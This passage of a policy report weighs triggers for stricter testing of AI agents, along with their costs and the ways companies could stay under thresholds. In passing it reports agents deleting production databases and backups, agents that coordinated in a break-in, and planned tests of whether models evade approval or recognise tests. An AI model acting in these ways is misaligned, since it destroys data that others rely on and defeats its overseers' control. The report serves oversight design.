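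| Untrusted input, sensitive access and outside effect together | Meta | Partly, by tracing data | Mistakes with no attacker | Agents whose outside effects are trivial | Declare a source trusted, or split the agent |
| Removal of step-by-step approval | Feng and colleagues, IMDA | The setting, but not the approver's attention | Approval without reading | Read-only agents that run unattended | Put many actions behind one click |
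| Power to change its own permissions or create agents | Sharkey and colleagues, ARC | Direct powers only | Agents that get access by asking for it | Helpers with no extra rights | Have a script grant every request |
| Number of users | EU and Chinese law | Usually, from company records | Affected people who aren't users | Popular but harmless services | Count users narrowly |
| Model capability | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Only with good access to the model | Weak models with broad permissions | Strong models with little to act on | Test half-heartedly, or redefine the threshold |

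### Write access and irreversible actions

Write access matters most when other people rely on the data. A person may notice if the email agent misfiles a message in their own mailbox, but if it changes an address in a customer list, the whole team may use the wrong address before anyone finds the error. ARC's main rubric doesn't make this distinction, and permission to modify any content takes an agent out of the lowest tier. Its separate guide for coding assistants comes closer to making it. Liu and colleagues expect a tool that only suggests code to be in Tier 1, one that changes files with approval in Tier 2, and one connected to live systems in Tier 3.

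Write access is too broad a trigger for lengthy tests. By February 2026, tools that change something made up 65% of downloads in Stein's study, so a large share of agents would need the tests. Write access works better as a trigger for a short check, such as a day of prompt injection tests.

Irreversible actions are rarer, at 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The share of agents that take at least one such action could be higher, because an agent that edits 200 files and then sends one email would still meet the condition.

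People can also disagree about what is irreversible. PocketOS had backups of its production database, so its staff could have called a deletion reversible until an agent deleted the backups too. An outsider can settle many such disputes by deleting a test message from the agent's account and trying to recover it a week later, using only copies that the agent can't reach. This test won't reveal damage that builds up, such as a million misfiled messages that nobody will move back, even though moving any one of them is easy.

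### Attackers and approvers

An attacker can exploit an agent that has all three of Meta's properties, so the combination is a good trigger for adversarial tests. It is a poor trigger for other tests because agents can do damage without an attacker, as the ones that deleted the SaaStr and PocketOS databases did. One of Meta's examples, the "High-Velocity Internal Coder", writes and runs code on some of a company's live systems with as little human involvement as possible. It satisfies the Rule of Two if the company filters out data from untrusted authors, but it could still delete a database by mistake.

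To verify the condition, an outsider would have to find every route by which a stranger's text can reach the model, and the company has a reason to overlook some. For example, a shared calendar looks like an internal source, but people outside the company can add text to it by sending invitations.

Removing the approval step is easier to spot, since it usually means changing a setting. It would also require a new certificate under Feng and colleagues' scheme if it raised the agent's autonomy level. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. In Anthropic's sample, people already seemed to be less involved in harder tasks, taking part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Requiring tests when the approval step is removed is compatible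 with Anthropic's position, because a company may still drop the step once it has tested the agent without it.

The right response is less clear when an automatic check replaces the person. Willison thinks Claude Code's auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they get tired and stop reading. But he points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. Switching to an automatic check should probably count as removing approval, at least for testing. The number of planted errors a company's staff caught doesn't show how many the automatic check would catch.

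A company could also keep the approval button but have each click approve fifty messages. A trigger based on how long approvers spend on each action would be harder to evade than one based on whether the button exists.

### Agents that extend their own powers

Once an agent can change its own permissions, the other permission triggers stop being reliable, because its tier was based only on the permissions it started with. The six cybersecurity agencies say agents must never be able to do this. Banning it is better than adding more tests, except perhaps for an agent whose job is to manage other accounts.

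Outsiders can check direct powers by looking at the account's administrative rights, but indirect powers, such as configuration C's ability to ask the IT department for more access, are harder to find.

The power to create other agents is a less obvious danger. ARC gives an agent that directs a fleet of other agents the top score for control authority, which puts it in the top tier. But coding agents now often delegate parts of a job to helper agents, and a helper with the same permissions as its creator mostly speeds up the work. A narrower trigger would apply only when the new agent gets a permission or budget that its creator lacks, or keeps running after its creator stops.

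The number of agents in the Hugging Face break-in would not by itself have triggered either version. OpenAI was already running the agents, so they didn't need to create one another, and they found a way to exchange messages. The number of copies that can communicate is therefore worth its own threshold.

### User counts and capability thresholds

A user count is the easiest trigger for a regulator to apply, but it leaves out people who receive an agent's messages without using it. A company could count recipients from the mail server's log, but only after the agent had written to them. It could instead cap the number of recipients in advance and treat any increase in the cap as a trigger. A cap is easier to verify than a forecast of how many people will receive messages.

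Capability thresholds can apply before anyone outside the developer has used the model, but outsiders who can't see the developer's tests have little way to check the results.

### Who can see what an agent may do

A model developer often can't tell what its customers allow the model to do. Anthropic can see each request that a customer's agent sends through its API, and can often infer that the agent has a tool for sending mail. But it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session, and it can't see whether a person reviews the message later, so configuration B could look just like C. A developer that publishes a model's weights may not see any of the requests.

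Developers know much more about their own products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish and see whether the user has turned off approval.

The email company knows its agent's tools, default settings and number of users. Its business customers know better which folders people share, whether the backups work and whether approvers read what they approve. The mail server's operator can see the agent's account permissions and log every deletion, but may not know which model is using the account, or even that an agent is using it.

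No single party can apply all seven triggers. The model developer is the natural party to apply capability thresholds. The email company can apply thresholds based on tools, approval and users, and its customers can apply those that depend on their own data. Regulators can check user counts against company records, but they need inspections or audits for most of the rest.

Settings that customers control are the most likely to go untested. The email company may sell configuration B with a setting that turns it into C, and customers who use that setting lack both the expertise and the access to test the result. The company should test C before offering the setting, even if it expects few customers to use it.

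### Any one trigger, several together, or a grid

The strictest way to combine triggers is to require stricter evaluation when any one of them is met, as ARC does with its scores of 3. The draft of China's rules on human-like AI services also worked this way, as CTILS explains.

Other rules combine several conditions. California's heavier duties apply only to a company that meets both the compute and the revenue threshold, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

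A rule that applies when any one trigger is met covers far more agents than a rule that requires several at once. Suppose each of the seven triggers applied to a fifth of all agents, independently of the others. If any one were enough, 79% of agents would need stricter testing (1 − 0.8⁷). If three particular triggers had to apply together, only 0.8% would (0.2³). Real triggers overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but still large.

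Requiring several conditions also makes a rule easier to evade, because a company has to avoid only one of them. A rule triggered by any single condition is harder to evade, but it also catches useful products. Liu and colleagues mention the ambient voice technology used in Britain's National Health Service, which has high-risk features but has made clinical work much more efficient.

A company can get some of the benefit of both approaches by letting any trigger start a quick check and requiring extensive tests only if the check finds a problem or several triggers apply.

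The third option is a grid, with permissions on one axis and capability on the other. Sharkey and colleagues drew the axes but did not fill in the cells. The grid below fills them in for the email agent, as an untested illustration. It compares a weaker model, which is below every developer's capability thresholds, with a stronger one that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
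|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | Check a few hundred summaries, and try to leak data through images and links | Also test whether the model can get around read-only access |
| Configuration B | Test for prompt injection, and plant errors to see how many the approvers catch | Also test whether the model can get around the approval step or talk people into approving harmful messages |
| Configuration C | Run enough trials for the tolerable failure rate, hire skilled attackers, and release in stages | Also test whether the model can exceed its permissions, with outside evaluators who can read its reasoning and check whether it recognizes tests |

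If any single trigger were enough, B would need the same tests as C, because sending a message is irreversible. If the rule required both an irreversible action and the removal of approval, A and B would need no extra tests, even with the stronger model. The grid treats each of the six cases differently.

It also avoids part of the problem of weighing capability against affordances. Going down a column mostly adds tests of how the agent uses its permissions, while going across a row adds tests of whether it can exceed them. Configuration A with the stronger model and configuration C with the weaker one therefore need different tests, and evaluators don't have to decide which is riskier overall.

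The grid still has an abrupt cutoff between its columns. If the company upgrades to a model just over the cutoff, the agent needs the additional tests even though its permissions are the same. And a company that rents its model has to trust the developer about which column the model is in.

### Staying under the line

Hardly any binding rules depend on an agent's permissions yet, so there is little direct evidence of companies redesigning agents to avoid stricter tests. The EU's user threshold for online services is the closest comparison.

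In February 2024, the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million users in the EU, 9% below the 45 million at which the strictest rules apply. The EU investigated whether the figure was accurate, while Telegram maintained that it was below the threshold, according to DW. Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reports that the European Commission's research center tried to work out the true number itself. A later official answer to the European Parliament confirmed that Telegram had still not been designated as subject to the strictest rules. The case shows that a company can remain just under a threshold while officials doubt its figures, though it doesn't prove that Telegram undercounted.

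The online retailer Zalando disputed which of its users should count. It sells its own goods alongside those of partners, and it claimed 30 million users based on its partners' share of sales. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected its challenge (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*). The judges accepted the Commission's figure of more than 83 million because Zalando couldn't tell its partners' users from its own, RTÉ reports. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to agents. If a company can't show which of its agents can delete data, the regulator could assume they all can.

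Even an honest company has to decide which part of a product to count. The European Commission based its designation of WhatsApp on one feature, Channels, rather than on private messaging (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). OpenAI's declared total for ChatGPT covers only people who use search, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The email company could similarly count only users who have turned on automatic sending, which would be reasonable for a trigger about sending but not for one about leaks.

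The easiest way for agents to evade a threshold is probably splitting. The company could divide configuration C into one agent that reads mail and another that sends it. Neither would have all three of Meta's properties on paper, but if the first agent passes text to the second, that text can carry a hidden instruction. Giving the group the tier of its riskiest member, as ARC does, doesn't account for danger that comes from the combination. It would be better to combine the permissions of all the agents that exchange data and test them as one system. California's law deals with corporate splitting in much the same way, by counting affiliates' revenue together with the developer's (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025).

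Thresholds can also change before a law takes effect. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers with annual recommendations to the legislature. If developers learn to stay under the threshold, lawmakers will have to change it themselves.

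### What stricter testing costs, and who pays

Even ordinary tests of agents are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in API fees. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one benchmark can exceed $2,200 with more expensive models and longer tasks, and that teams repeat the tests after each change to the prompt, the model or the software around it. If the email company spent $800 testing each two-week update, it would pay about $21,000 a year. Running each test eight times to measure the agent's consistency would raise that to $166,000.

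*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 trials, or $1.84 each, compared with the ten cents assumed in the previous section. At $1.84, the 30,000 trials for ten users would cost about $55,000 instead of $3,000, and the 300 million for a million users would cost about $550 million. Email tasks should be cheaper than the leaderboard's coding and science tasks, but no company would run 300 million trials at anything near this price. A company with that many users would have to rely on approval and narrower permissions to reduce the number of trials needed.

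Methods for reducing evaluation costs don't suit this purpose well. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes how testers can cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, while preserving the ranking of agents, by keeping only tasks of medium difficulty. But a company looking for rare failures also needs the easy tasks, because its users will assume the agent gets those right.

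Hugging Face also warns that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists are now limited more by money than by technical ability. Some money is wasted because a developer, a university and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same test and publish only a final score. If they shared their full records, the next tester could spend its money on something new. But records from an agent that works in a private mailbox may contain data that the company can't share.

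Who pays for stricter evaluation depends on the trigger, and capability thresholds put most of the cost on a few wealthy developers. Illinois goes furthest, as large frontier developers there will have to hire their own auditors for annual audits (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). They must also pay assessments that help fund the law's administration, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

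Triggers based on permissions or use put the cost on everyone who deploys an agent, including public bodies. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to a state fiscal analysis quoted in AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*. AEI is a think tank critical of the bill, and the estimate covers appeals and corrections as well as audits. Still, it suggests that the total cost can be very large even if each deployer's share is modest.

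An outside audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level starts at $300,000, which a small company can't afford. If permission to delete mail permanently triggers an audit, the company will probably give up that permission. That is a good result if few customers need permanent deletion. If many do, they may turn to a larger competitor that can pay for the audit, or to an agent whose maker ignores the rule.
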